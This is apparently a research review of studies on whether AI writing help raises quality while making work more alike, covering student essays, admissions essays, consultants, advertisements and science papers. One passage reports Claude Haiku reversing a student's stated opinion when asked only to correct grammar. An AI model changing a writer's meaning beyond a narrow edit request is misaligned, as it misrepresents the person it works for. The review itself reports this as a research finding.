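Inoshita and colleagues count a significant gain in quality as a tradeoff if the variance of at least one of the five other features falls significantly. This is a weak criterion, because an instruction meets it even if the other four features become more varied. If improving essays made them more alike, the instruction that raised quality most should also reduce variety most. *Rewrite* raised quality most and reduced the variance of structural originality and argument depth most, but *improve* reduced the variance of cohesion most, and *rewrite* increased the spread of perspectives most. Three instructions are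 too few to establish whether larger gains in quality bring larger losses of variety.

A narrow spread of scores is weak evidence that the essays have similar content, and it isn't always bad. Inoshita and colleagues say that more uniform cohesion may be good for students.

A wide spread of scores isn't good evidence of variety either. The essays GPT-5-mini wrote alone had more varied scores than the students' essays for both argument depth and range of perspectives. But those essays came from one model answering the same two assignments repeatedly, so they are unlikely to contain more varied thinking than the essays of 1,375 students.

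### One family of models as writer and grader

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 come from the same family, and models tend to overrate work by other models in their family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this even when the grader only had to check whether an answer met objective requirements. On a medical test, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of models did.

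If GPT-5 scored every revised essay too high by the same amount, the average would rise but the variance wouldn't change, which is partly why Inoshita and colleagues concentrate on variance. But if GPT-5 gives a 4 to almost any essay in a familiar, polished style, that bias would reduce the variance too.

An AI grader from another company might not solve this. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models generally preferred model-written descriptions, but had no detectable extra preference for those they had written themselves. Human graders would therefore be a better check, but the school-essay study had none.

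GPT-5 also gave all six scores in a single reply. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 models on essays and found that scores given this way reflect a common impression of the essay (*halo*). Asking for each score separately halved this effect. The improvements in quality and cohesion may therefore partly be the same impression counted twice.

### Revision without the student

No student took part in the revisions. Students can reject a suggestion, restore a sentence they liked or ask for another attempt, so experiments with real writers are needed to see how much of the effect remains. The study can still show what happens when students accept a full revision without reading it. The same essays were revised under all three instructions, so differences between keen and reluctant AI users can't explain the results.

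Across the five features other than quality, the revised essays' average profile was more than twice as far from the originals as from the essays AI wrote alone. It also fell off the straight line between the two, which the researchers take as a sign that human and AI writing combined into something new. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked for different things. The profile was furthest from the line under *strengthen*, the only instruction that asked for counterarguments.

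*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares AI revisions with the writers' own, which this study does not. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini and to models from Google and Anthropic. On a map based on embeddings, the students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the AI revisions moved them further and in much the same direction, whichever model made them.

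Essays that all move equally far in the same direction stay the same distance apart, so a shared direction doesn't by itself make them more alike. But some revisions also changed students' opinions. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. When asked to correct the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed the comparison.

Narrow instructions still helped. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini only to correct grammar, it moved the essays about a fifth as far as when they asked it to rewrite them at a similar length. (They call the second request a minimal edit, although its wording asks for a rewrite.)

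### Measuring how rare an argument is

*Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare the points that essays make. A language model lists each essay's claims, reasons, evidence, counterarguments and rebuttals. A program turns each claim into an embedding and finds the five most similar claims in the collection. The claim's rarity is one minus its average similarity to those five, and the essay's score is the average rarity of its claims. The same method gives a score for evidence.

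For example, many students write that fewer cars would mean cleaner air. If the five claims closest to that one have similarities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, the average is 0.96 and the rarity is 0.04. For the claim that empty car parks could become sports grounds, the five highest similarities might be 0.86, 0.84, 0.83, 0.81 and 0.81, which average 0.83 and give a rarity of 0.17.

These figures are close to the actual averages. Claim rarity averaged 0.170 in the same 1,375 student essays and 0.037 in 1,000 essays on the same topics by older AI models. Evidence rarity averaged 0.092 and 0.048. The structure of the arguments was almost as unusual in the AI essays as in the students', so measuring structure alone would have missed most of the difference.

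Focusing on close matches avoids a weakness of the Bocconi measure, which could make identical answers look far apart because it averaged over all pairs of ideas. With this method, a claim that many students share gets a low score whatever else is in the essay. However, the Bocconi researchers had a model reword every idea, while this method stays close to the student's wording. A common claim with odd phrasing or spelling mistakes can therefore look rare, which probably explains some of the gap between students and AI.

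The measure is not ready for grading. Inoshita and colleagues haven't compared it with experts' judgements of originality, and when different models extracted the claims, the rarity scores correlated at only 0.48 on average. They also recommend a collection of at least 300 essays. In a test of structural rarity, rankings based on 30 to 50 essays correlated at only about 0.5 with those based on the full collection.

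They also report a correlation of −0.67 between quality and claim rarity, which they interpret as a tradeoff between quality and originality. But they seem to have calculated it across student and AI essays together. The AI essays had higher quality scores (0.998 on average, against 0.609) and more common claims. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, this difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.64, even if quality and rarity were unrelated within each group. Better student essays may therefore have had claims almost as rare as those in weaker ones.

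Neither paper applies the measure to the 4,125 revised essays. Doing so would be a better test, because each revised essay can be compared with its own original. Researchers would first need to restate the claims from both versions in the same plain wording, so that corrected spelling doesn't count as a loss of originality.

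## Admissions essays and coursework before and after ChatGPT

Students could not accept or reject the revisions that Inoshita and colleagues studied. Normally, students decide whether to use a chatbot, what to ask it and how much of its answer to keep, and sometimes a university place depends on the result. To study this everyday use, researchers compare work written before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with work written afterwards.

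Comparisons of work from before and after ChatGPT can include hundreds of thousands of people whose writing had real consequences for them, which no experiment could match. But ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so there is no similar group that went without it. Anything else that changed around the same time can therefore look like an effect of AI. Researchers also rarely know who used ChatGPT and may have no comparable marks for the work.

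*How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) reports that the average answer in an online course grew from about 150 to 230 tokens (words and parts of words), with a jump around March 2023. With some encoders, the added length alone could make the answers look more alike. This is less of a risk with admissions essays, because they have a fixed word limit.

### Estimating AI use from word patterns

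Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, analysed 81,663 applications to a selective, engineering-focused US university from the 2020 to 2024 admissions cycles. Only the 2024 cycle counts as "after ChatGPT", because the deadline for the 2023 cycle came only a month after ChatGPT's release. The researchers compared richer and poorer applicants by whether they had received an application fee waiver for financial need.

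Nobody recorded which applicants used AI, so Lee and colleagues estimated AI use from the words in each essay. They had GPT-4o answer the same essay questions and compared the word patterns in its answers with those in essays from before 2024. For each new essay, they then used a program to find the mix of human and AI text that best accounted for its words.

Suppose words such as "tapestry" and "resilience" make up 1% of human essays and 5% of AI essays. They should then make up 1.4% of an essay that is one-tenth AI (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%), so an essay with that share gets an estimate of 10%. But in a 620-word essay, the difference between 1% and 1.4% is only two or three words. The real program is more precise because it uses the whole vocabulary, but Lee and colleagues still treat the estimates as a guide to trends, not as proof that any individual used AI.

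The estimates for essays from the earlier cycles are also too high. They average 3% to 5%, although hardly any of the writers could have used ChatGPT, so some of the 2024 average must be error too. The program was also trained to recognise GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, after the 2024 applicants had applied. The AI essays it was trained on were written from scratch, so it may miss a student's own draft that AI has tidied up.

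| 2024 cycle | No fee waiver | Fee waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated share of AI text | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Applicants with an estimate above 13% | 18.7% | 22.7% |
| Applicants admitted or waitlisted | 26.3% | 12.3% |
| Reduction in odds of admission at an estimate of 13% | 11% | 22% |
| Reduction in odds of admission at an estimate of 20% | 17% | 33% |

About 40% of applicants in each group had an estimate of zero. The averages differ by 0.15 SD, mostly because more fee-waived applicants had high estimates.

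### What became more alike

In 2020, essays by applicants with fee waivers used shorter words, were easier to read, and had a higher *type-token ratio* (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) than other applicants' essays. By 2024, the two groups' averages on these measures were nearly equal, and the averages for admitted and rejected applicants had also moved closer. The gaps were already narrowing before ChatGPT, but they narrowed faster after 2023. Lee and colleagues think the earlier narrowing could reflect wider access to essay coaching.

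The researchers chart these changes and also give 2024 figures for applicants with detectable AI use. Among these applicants, those without and with a fee waiver had nearly the same average word length (4.71 and 4.72 letters) and type-token ratio (0.52 and 0.51). But fee-waived applicants still wrote essays that were 3.2% shorter and scored 5.1% lower on MTLD, a measure of how long a text continues before its vocabulary becomes repetitive.

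Essays by fee-waived and rejected applicants changed most, and estimated AI use also rose most in those groups. Lee and colleagues suggest that a chatbot replaces the tutors and essay coaches that richer families can pay for. The two groups overlap, so the two patterns are partly the same. According to the table, fee-waived applicants made up about 35% of those rejected in 2024 but only 17% of those admitted or waitlisted.

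Another possibility is that poorer applicants use AI no more than richer ones but leave more of its wording in place. The detector would then pick up a difference in editing. Applicants whose writing started further from the polished style could also move further towards it with the same amount of help.

But the averages of two groups can converge while individual essays remain as varied as before. Suppose fee-waived applicants' words had been 0.3 SD shorter on average in 2020 and the gap then vanished. These applicants made up 31% of the 2024 sample, so closing a gap of that size would by itself reduce the total variance in word length by only about 2% (0.31 × 0.69 × 0.3²). To detect homogenisation, the researchers would have to compare the spread among all applicants in each year, or the distances between their essays.

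Word length and vocabulary also have little to do with what an essay is about. One applicant might describe translating for her grandmother at the hospital, and another building a telescope that never worked. If both ask a chatbot for more formal wording, their essays may score the same on both measures, even though the stories are still different.

### Estimated AI use and admission

Applicants with higher estimates were less likely to be admitted or waitlisted, even when Lee and colleagues compared people with similar grades, test scores and other characteristics. The reduction in odds was about twice as large for applicants with fee waivers.

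The two groups' declines are much more similar in percentage points. If we apply the reductions at an estimate of 13% to each group's average success rate, the chance falls from 26.3% to about 24.0% for applicants without a fee waiver and from 12.3% to about 9.8% for those with one. Both groups lose a little over two points, but this is a larger proportion of the poorer applicants' chance because theirs was lower to begin with. The difference between the groups is also uncertain (*p* = 0.023).

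None of this shows that using AI lowered anyone's chances. An applicant who wrote the essay the night before the deadline may have relied on ChatGPT and also submitted an application that was weaker in parts the data don't cover, such as recommendation letters. A dull essay written without help can also get a high estimate of AI use if it resembles the dull essays GPT-4o writes. Admissions officers presumably rejected such essays before ChatGPT existed. Lee and colleagues link the estimates to admission only within the 2024 cycle. Repeating the analysis on earlier essays would be a useful check, because a link that already existed in 2021 can't be due to ChatGPT.

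The researchers argue that poorer applicants may face more suspicion when their writing is polished. Accounting for vocabulary, length and sentence structure reduced the difference between the groups by only 7.1%, which the researchers take as a sign that readers judge AI use differently depending on the applicant. That is possible, but other factors missing from the data could also explain the remaining difference.

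The gap in success rates between richer and poorer applicants widened from 10.7 percentage points in the earlier cycles to 14.0 in 2024. Lee and colleagues write that AI use helps explain this, but results in their appendix make that unlikely. The relative position of fee-waived applicants worsened between the 2022 and 2023 cycles, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and didn't measurably change between 2023 and 2024. The more likely cause, which they suggest in the same appendix, is that universities were ending the pandemic policies that had let people apply without test scores.

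The 2023–24 result is imprecise, however, with a confidence interval that runs from a 22% fall to a 30% rise in poorer applicants' relative odds. The Supreme Court also restricted race-conscious admissions in June 2023, between the two cycles, so even a clear change would have had more than one possible explanation.

### Ten years of psychology reports

In *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*, Mak and Walasek (2025) studied 4,820 research reports that 2,000 psychology undergraduates in the United Kingdom wrote between 2016 and 2025. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they had marks for the writing itself. With ten years of reports, they could also project trends from before ChatGPT forward and check whether later writing departed from them.

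Mak and Walasek's *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students used a wider and more sophisticated vocabulary and a more formal style after ChatGPT's release. Their tone also became more positive, whatever the topic and whether or not their results were statistically significant. Mak and Walasek also tracked eight words associated with ChatGPT: crucial, comprehensive, intricate, pivotal, delve, underscore, utilise and align. Use of these words rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025, perhaps because students had learned to remove them. A detector trained on such words would have shown a fall in AI use that year even if students were using it just as much.

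None of the students disclosed using AI, despite clear guidelines, so the researchers had GPT models rewrite reports from before ChatGPT. The rewritten versions resembled the later reports in style and tone more closely than the originals did. This makes AI a plausible cause of the change, though it can't show how many students used AI.

Grades and examiners' feedback showed no discernible change. The University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished* suggests that reasoning and interpretation still matter more to examiners than style. But stable grades are weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because examiners may judge each report against others from the same year. Grades could then stay the same even if all the reports improved. A fairer test would have examiners mark old and new reports together without knowing the dates.

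Researchers at another university measured writing quality directly and got a different result. KQED's *Who Are the Biggest Early Beneficiaries of ChatGPT?* describes their analysis of more than a million student submissions to online discussion boards, which found that international students benefited most. That would narrow the gap in writing quality if international students had started out as weaker writers.

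Mak and Walasek measured the vocabulary, tone and readability of each report but list no outcome that compares one report with another, so their results can't show whether the reports became more alike. In the university's press release, Mak raises the homogenisation of students' voices as a concern, not a finding.

### What each further essay adds

In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025) compared essays by college applicants with essays by GPT-4, in three studies with 2,200 admissions essays. They measured the *diversity growth rate*, which is how much each additional essay adds to the range of ideas in the collection. According to Apeejay News, the applicants wrote their essays between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT was available, and GPT-4 answered the same questions.

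In the group's early analysis, *Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content*, Moon, Kronthal and colleagues (2024) took 200 essays by randomly chosen applicants, 200 by applicants spread evenly over six racial and ethnic groups, and 200 by GPT-4. A program scored the range of meanings in a text. The researchers then drew between 2 and 34 essays at random, scored them together and repeated this thousands of times. They measured what the extra essays contributed as the gain over the average score of a single essay.

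For the randomly chosen applicants, the gain from *n* essays was about 3.00 + 0.59 × ln(*n*). For GPT-4, the gain was about 0.54 + 0.04 × ln(*n*). The table gives values from these curves and from the curve for the evenly mixed group.

| Essays scored together | Random applicants | Evenly mixed applicants | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| 34 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |

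After the second GPT-4 essay, the next 32 together added about 0.1 points, while 32 more essays by random applicants added 1.7. Essays from the evenly mixed group added the most, which suggests that applicants from different backgrounds contribute different material.

The difference between single essays was much smaller. On the same scale, GPT-4's essays averaged 826.9 and those by random applicants averaged 829.9, with a standard deviation of about 8 among the applicants' essays. Someone who read one essay of each kind would have little reason to expect such a large difference between the collections. The score depends on distances in meaning rather than a count of ideas, so unusual wording may raise it even without a new idea.

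Moon and colleagues (2025) found that the gap between people and GPT-4 grew as they added essays. Changing the instructions or the model's settings didn't close it.

This is good evidence about GPT-4, but students don't normally submit an essay written by a model that knows nothing about them. An applicant can tell the chatbot about her grandmother and the hospital, give it a draft, and delete whatever sounds wrong. When GPT-4 gets only the essay question, it has to invent a life, and it invents similar lives each time. Inoshita and colleagues criticise much of the research for comparing text by AI alone with text by people alone and leaving out people who get help from AI. If the estimates by Lee and colleagues are roughly right, AI text made up about a tenth of a typical application essay in 2024, compared with 100% of the GPT-4 essays here.

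### More varied words, more similar ideas

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues have since studied essays that applicants submitted. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* compares personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. An earlier version of the work, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports that the applicants applied to four US universities.

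After ChatGPT's release, the words in the essays became more varied, but the ideas became less varied. Sentences within each essay became more similar in meaning (lower within-piece diversity), and so did whole essays by different applicants (lower collective diversity). For example, an applicant may now write separate sentences about resilience, perseverance and fortitude that all make the same point, and many other applicants may make that point too.

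This also shows why the features that Lee and colleagues measured can't be used as a proxy for ideas. Researchers who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that the essays were becoming more diverse.

Raters judged the later essays to be more creative. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the essays' more varied vocabulary, which outweighed the loss of variety in ideas even though these raters, unlike the graders at Bocconi, were judging creativity itself, and even when they considered many essays together. If quality means how creative an essay seems, this is a tradeoff between quality and diversity outside the laboratory, though that is only one part of good writing.

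With so many applicants, even a tiny change would be statistically significant, so we can't infer from the direction of the result whether an admissions officer would notice the difference. But as at Middlebury, the average may hide a larger change among those who used AI heavily.

The changes were largest among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities, which fits the evidence that AI suggestions move Indian writers towards American style. But the Supreme Court's ruling may have affected the same applicants. If more of them wrote about how race had shaped their lives, their essays would have become more similar in theme even without AI. The checks in *Impersonal Statements*, another earlier version, address trends that began before ChatGPT and the effects of the pandemic. Accounting for a change of subject in response to the ruling would require a separate check, such as comparing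 only essays on the same theme.

The group's controlled experiments are better evidence that AI can cause the pattern. According to To Vima, students uploaded admissions essays they had written before 2022 and had AI either revise them or write new ones. In both cases, the words became more varied, but the ideas became less varied and the essays more alike. The revised essays stayed more distinct than the new ones, so comparing human essays with fully AI-written ones probably exaggerates the loss for students who start from their own draft.

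## Consulting, teamwork and scientific research

Students and applicants write for someone who grades or selects them. At work, someone also has to use the result, and a firm may need ten different proposals for one task and a single correct answer for the next. Similar work therefore does more harm in some tasks than in others.

### Management consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The title refers to how AI does some tasks well and others badly, even when people find them equally hard. The researchers set one assignment of each kind, and each consultant did only one. Within each assignment, they randomly chose who worked without AI, who had GPT-4, and who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

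For the assignment that suited GPT-4, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. In 90 minutes, they worked through up to 18 questions, from listing at least ten ideas to writing a press release. The other 373 had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from staff interviews, and only those who read the notes carefully would see that the obvious conclusion was wrong.

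| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe assignment: average score (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe assignment: standard deviation of scores | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Creativity of each shoe idea (1 to 10) | 4.04 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Brand assignment: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand assignment: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

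GPT-4 raised scores on the shoe assignment by 30% to 34%. An earlier version of the paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), used a different set of grades and reported an average gain of about 40%. The gain is roughly three standard deviations, but that figure is inflated because each consultant's score averages many answers, which reduces the spread between consultants.

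The 2023 version also reports that consultants who scored in the lower half on a first task without AI improved by 43% once they had it, while those in the upper half improved by 17%. This difference may not show that AI levelled performance, because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time anyway, and there is no comparison with consultants who never got AI. Overall, scores were more spread out with GPT-4 than without it.

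### Similar shoes and wrong brands

The evidence on similarity comes from an appendix to the 2023 version, and the main text of the 2026 article leaves it out. Dell'Acqua and colleagues embedded each shoe idea separately and compared it with the ideas of all other consultants in the same condition. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 were more alike than ideas from those without it. The 100 lists that ChatGPT produced without a consultant were the most alike. The researchers chart these results but don't report the size of the difference, so we can't compare it with results from other experiments.

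Copying is a likely cause of the similarity. The researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn the closest GPT-4 response into each answer a consultant submitted. Consultants' average overlap was most often about 87%, which means about 130 edits in a 1,000-character answer. Consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text also got higher scores. Some may have refined the response over several prompts before copying it, which this measure can't detect.

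The shoe ideas test the tradeoff fairly directly because the researchers measured creativity and similarity on the same lists. Design students with experience in footwear rated the ideas without knowing that AI had helped with some of them. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 scored 12% to 14% higher. But the students rated each idea separately, so repeated ideas didn't lose marks. As in brainstorming, a company would care most about the best ideas, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that their averages don't show how GPT-4 affected those.

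In the brand assignment, AI probably made the answers less alike, but only because more of them were wrong. The company had three brands, and only one was the right choice. Two consultants picked at random from the group without AI would have about a 73% chance of recommending the same brand. For two consultants with GPT-4 and the introduction, the chance is between 44% and 52%, depending on how the wrong answers were divided between the other two brands.

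Agreement between consultants also became a less reliable sign that they were right. When two consultants without AI agree, they are right at least 97% of the time. With GPT-4 and the introduction, they are right between 69% and 82% of the time. A second opinion would therefore give a manager less protection against a wrong answer. The quality of the writing wouldn't help the manager spot one either, since AI made arguments more coherent even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand.

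### Advertisements made with an AI partner

The consultants used GPT-4 through a chat window. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) studied people who shared a workspace with an *agent*, an AI system that can act without waiting for a request. They randomly assigned 2,234 online participants to work with another person or an agent running on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement.

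| Outcome | Effect of an AI partner |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | +50% |
| Quality of text (1 to 7) | +0.32 |
| Quality of images (1 to 7) | −0.14 |
| Raters' own likelihood of clicking (1 to 7) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Distance of text from the average for its condition | −0.094 |

The distance was about 0.30 with a human partner, so an AI partner reduced it by nearly a third. By the same approximation as for Doshi and Hauser's stories, the distance between two typical advertisements fell from about 0.51 to 0.37, or 27%. For the stories, it fell by about 8%, although the studies used different encoders. Ju and Aral didn't measure the similarity of the images.

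Unfinished advertisements may explain part of both the improvement in text and the loss of variety. Each advertisement had a headline, a main text and a description, and people with a human partner left some of these blank more often than people with an AI partner. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", so a blank field would have lowered the score. The share of advertisements with a main text was 17 percentage points higher with an AI partner. If a missing main text lowered the score by two points, this difference alone would raise the average by 0.34, as much as the whole measured gain. An advertisement with only a headline is also likely to have an unusual embedding, which would make the human teams' work look more varied. Comparing only complete advertisements would show how much of each effect remains.

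Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so part of the difference could come from each advertisement containing one person's ideas instead of two, whatever the agent contributed.

Among people with an AI partner, the agent wrote 58% of the text on average. Ju and Aral estimate that text written entirely by the agent would be rated 0.30 points higher than text written entirely by the person, and would be 0.083 closer to the group's average. Quality and similarity thus rose together with delegation among users of the same tool, as expected if there is a tradeoff. But people chose how much to delegate, and those who delegated little may also have left more fields blank.

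Ju and Aral also say that teams with an AI partner avoided the loss of variety if their messages concentrated on the task, but their results don't support this. They found no significant relationship between the share of messages about the task and the variety of the advertisements, which means only that such teams were about as varied as other teams with an AI partner. To make up for the loss of 0.094, talking about the task would have had to raise variety by about that much, but the estimated difference between sending only task messages and sending none is −0.024, a slight decrease.

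### How the advertisements performed

Ju and Aral then paid to show almost 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times and got 7,546 clicks. Advertisements by the two kinds of team performed about equally well in clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. The estimated difference in the odds of a click was −1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6% to +4%.

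Each additional point for an advertisement's text quality was associated with 3.5% more clicks and 5.5% more reading time. From this, Ju and Aral calculate that the AI partner's better text raised clicks by about 1%, which is too small to detect in the overall comparison. The calculation assumes that the text itself caused the extra clicks, but people who wrote better text may also have made advertisements that were better in other ways.

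The test on X provides little evidence about the harm from similarity, because the researchers kept the audiences for different advertisements separate, and people who see only one advertisement can't tire of similar ones. A real campaign may show the same person several advertisements, or try many and keep the best, and variety would be more valuable in both cases. Ju and Aral have a distance and a click rate for most of these advertisements, so they could at least check whether unusual ones attracted more clicks.

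### The topics that scientists study

Scientists also use AI to analyse data, and this may influence which questions they study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and its classifications agreed well with experts' judgements. It identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

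Most of this AI is unlike ChatGPT. The common methods include support vector machines, which learn to sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognise patterns in images. Large language models appear only in the last few years of the data, and the researchers call their analysis of that period preliminary. A geologist who uses a neural network to classify rock samples gets no suggestions from it about what to study or how to write the paper, so if the work of such scientists becomes more alike, it can't be because a chatbot gave them all the same idea.

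Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and began to lead research projects 1.37 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. The researchers used an encoder built for scientific papers to measure the "diameter" of the region that a random batch of papers covered, and the median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

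Papers that cite the same AI study also engage with one another 22% less. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes the result as "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on a popular topic without building on each other's results.

The comparison is observational, so the gains in output may not come from AI. The researchers can identify AI users only from their papers, and people who write more papers have more chances to be identified. If 1% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with two papers would have a 2% chance of at least one AI paper, and a scientist with fifty would have a 39% chance. AI users would look more productive even if the tools didn't help them. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists who published regularly and among those with similar early careers, which makes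 this bias less likely to be the whole explanation. But AI users may also have had more money, better data or more ambitious colleagues. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a paper on a popular topic has more potential readers to cite it.

The narrowing may also arise because abstracts of AI papers mention similar methods, which could bring their embeddings closer together even when the topics differ. Almost any group of papers that share a method might look narrower than the rest of science. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy, would show whether AI is unusual in this respect.

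Hao and colleagues overstate their result when they write in the abstract that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". They compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are less than 1% of the total. Even if every AI paper were about the same protein, the remaining 99% could cover as many topics as before. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI drew researchers away from topics they would otherwise have studied. Hao and colleagues think this is happening, because AI works best where data are plentiful. Following individual scientists before and after they adopt AI would test this better.

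### Forty-four years of papers at one conference

Academic writing could become more uniform even if its topics do not. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The papers come from all 44 meetings between 1982 and 2026, so the study could compare recent changes with what was normal before ChatGPT.

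The papers have become harder to read and use longer words, but their vocabulary has become more varied and their sentence lengths vary as much as before. Words associated with AI, such as "delve", became much more common around 2024 and then declined, much as they did in the British psychology reports. Kosch and colleagues conclude that the papers' prose did not become more alike.

Varied vocabulary is weak evidence that papers differ from one another, because every author could use a wider range of words and still choose the same ones as everyone else. Counting the phrases that different papers share is a more direct test. Shared phrasing began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and by 2026 it was back at its historical level. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, which may have affected how people wrote.

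The return to normal is a good reason to doubt that AI has caused a large, lasting convergence in these papers' wording, but a smaller effect could be hard to see. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI editing by late 2024. If the share at CHI were similar, both papers would show these signs in only about 5% of pairs. These authors are computing researchers, so they may also have learned to remove phrases that sound like ChatGPT.

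The researchers also say AI accelerated a long trend towards denser prose. The timing only partly supports this, since they date the acceleration to the early 2020s, at or before the first meeting whose authors could have used these tools.

### Where being different pays

The five kinds of work differ in what the researchers compared and in how much anyone gains from variety.

| Work | What the researchers compared | Result | Value of being different |
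|---|---|---|---|
| New shoes | Ideas | More alike with AI | High for a firm that wants real alternatives |
| Choice of brand | Recommendations | More wrong answers with AI, so probably less alike | None, since only one answer is right |
| Advertisements | Text | Much more alike with AI | Probably high within a campaign, but untested |
| Natural science | Topics | Slightly narrower range in AI papers | High for discovery, less clear for careers |
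| CHI papers | Phrasing | Temporary rise that began before ChatGPT | Low, since a familiar style helps readers |

Convergence was clearest in the two randomised experiments where people had to invent something and could submit the AI's text almost unchanged. The shoe assignment is much like the Bocconi case, in which students' ideas did not measurably converge, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared consultants only with others in the same condition, which makes convergence easier to detect. Many consultants also handed in GPT-4's text nearly word for word, while nobody has reported how much the Bocconi students copied.

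People gained nothing by being different in either experiment. The consultants' bonuses depended on how well they did, and the prizes for advertisements depended on their number, quality and clicks. Raghavan's model predicts that under these conditions everyone will choose the same strong answer.

Scientists face more mixed incentives. The second team to publish a result usually gets much less credit than the first, which is a reason to avoid crowded topics. But a crowded topic has more people who might cite the work, and often more data to analyse. AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, so their narrower range of topics doesn't seem to have much reduced the attention they get.

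## Experiments that change how the AI is used

Most of the experiments so far compared people who had AI with people who didn't. If the tradeoff between quality and variety is built into the tools, it should remain when people use them differently. Researchers can test this by giving people different kinds of AI help and measuring both the quality and the variety of their work. A kind of help avoids the tradeoff only if the work is better than unaided work and about as varied. Keeping the work varied is not enough, because people can do that without AI.

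The reasoning lesson at Bocconi and the more specific revision instruction for school essays both changed how the AI was used, but neither study reported how much one person's work differed from another's within each condition. Several newer experiments do report this.

### Who thinks of the metaphor

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 online participants for metaphors about a boring class, disgusting food, a terrible film and a messy room. About half were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other first languages among them. Everyone completed the sentences "It feels like ___. This is because ___."

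One group worked alone. A second group got five complete answers from GPT-4o, which they could copy, change or ignore. A third group had to write their own metaphor before GPT-4o offered five explanations for it. Then 351 other people rated the answers from 0 to 100 without knowing whether AI had helped.

The table shows changes compared with working alone. Similarity is how close each answer is to the average of the other answers on the same topic in the same condition. The figures for second-language writers are sums of terms from the published regressions.

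| Change compared with no AI | Native, AI ideas | Native, AI explanations | Second-language, AI ideas | Second-language, AI explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of metaphors | +0.036 | +0.007 | +0.051 | +0.012 |
| Similarity of whole answers | +0.028 | +0.046 | +0.055 | +0.059 |
| Novelty and surprise | +4.8 | +2.9 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Fit and quality of explanation | +3.1 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.5 |

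The two smallest changes in metaphor similarity and the rating changes below two points could easily be due to chance. The rise of 0.036 is about 0.3 SD, close to the average loss of diversity in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis.

Dong and Yakura conclude that the loss of variety occurs when writers are coming up with ideas. Without AI, second-language writers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers' (average similarity 0.398, against 0.421). When AI supplied ideas, the two groups' metaphors were almost equally varied, at 0.451 and 0.457. When AI supplied explanations, second-language writers' metaphors remained more varied than native speakers'.

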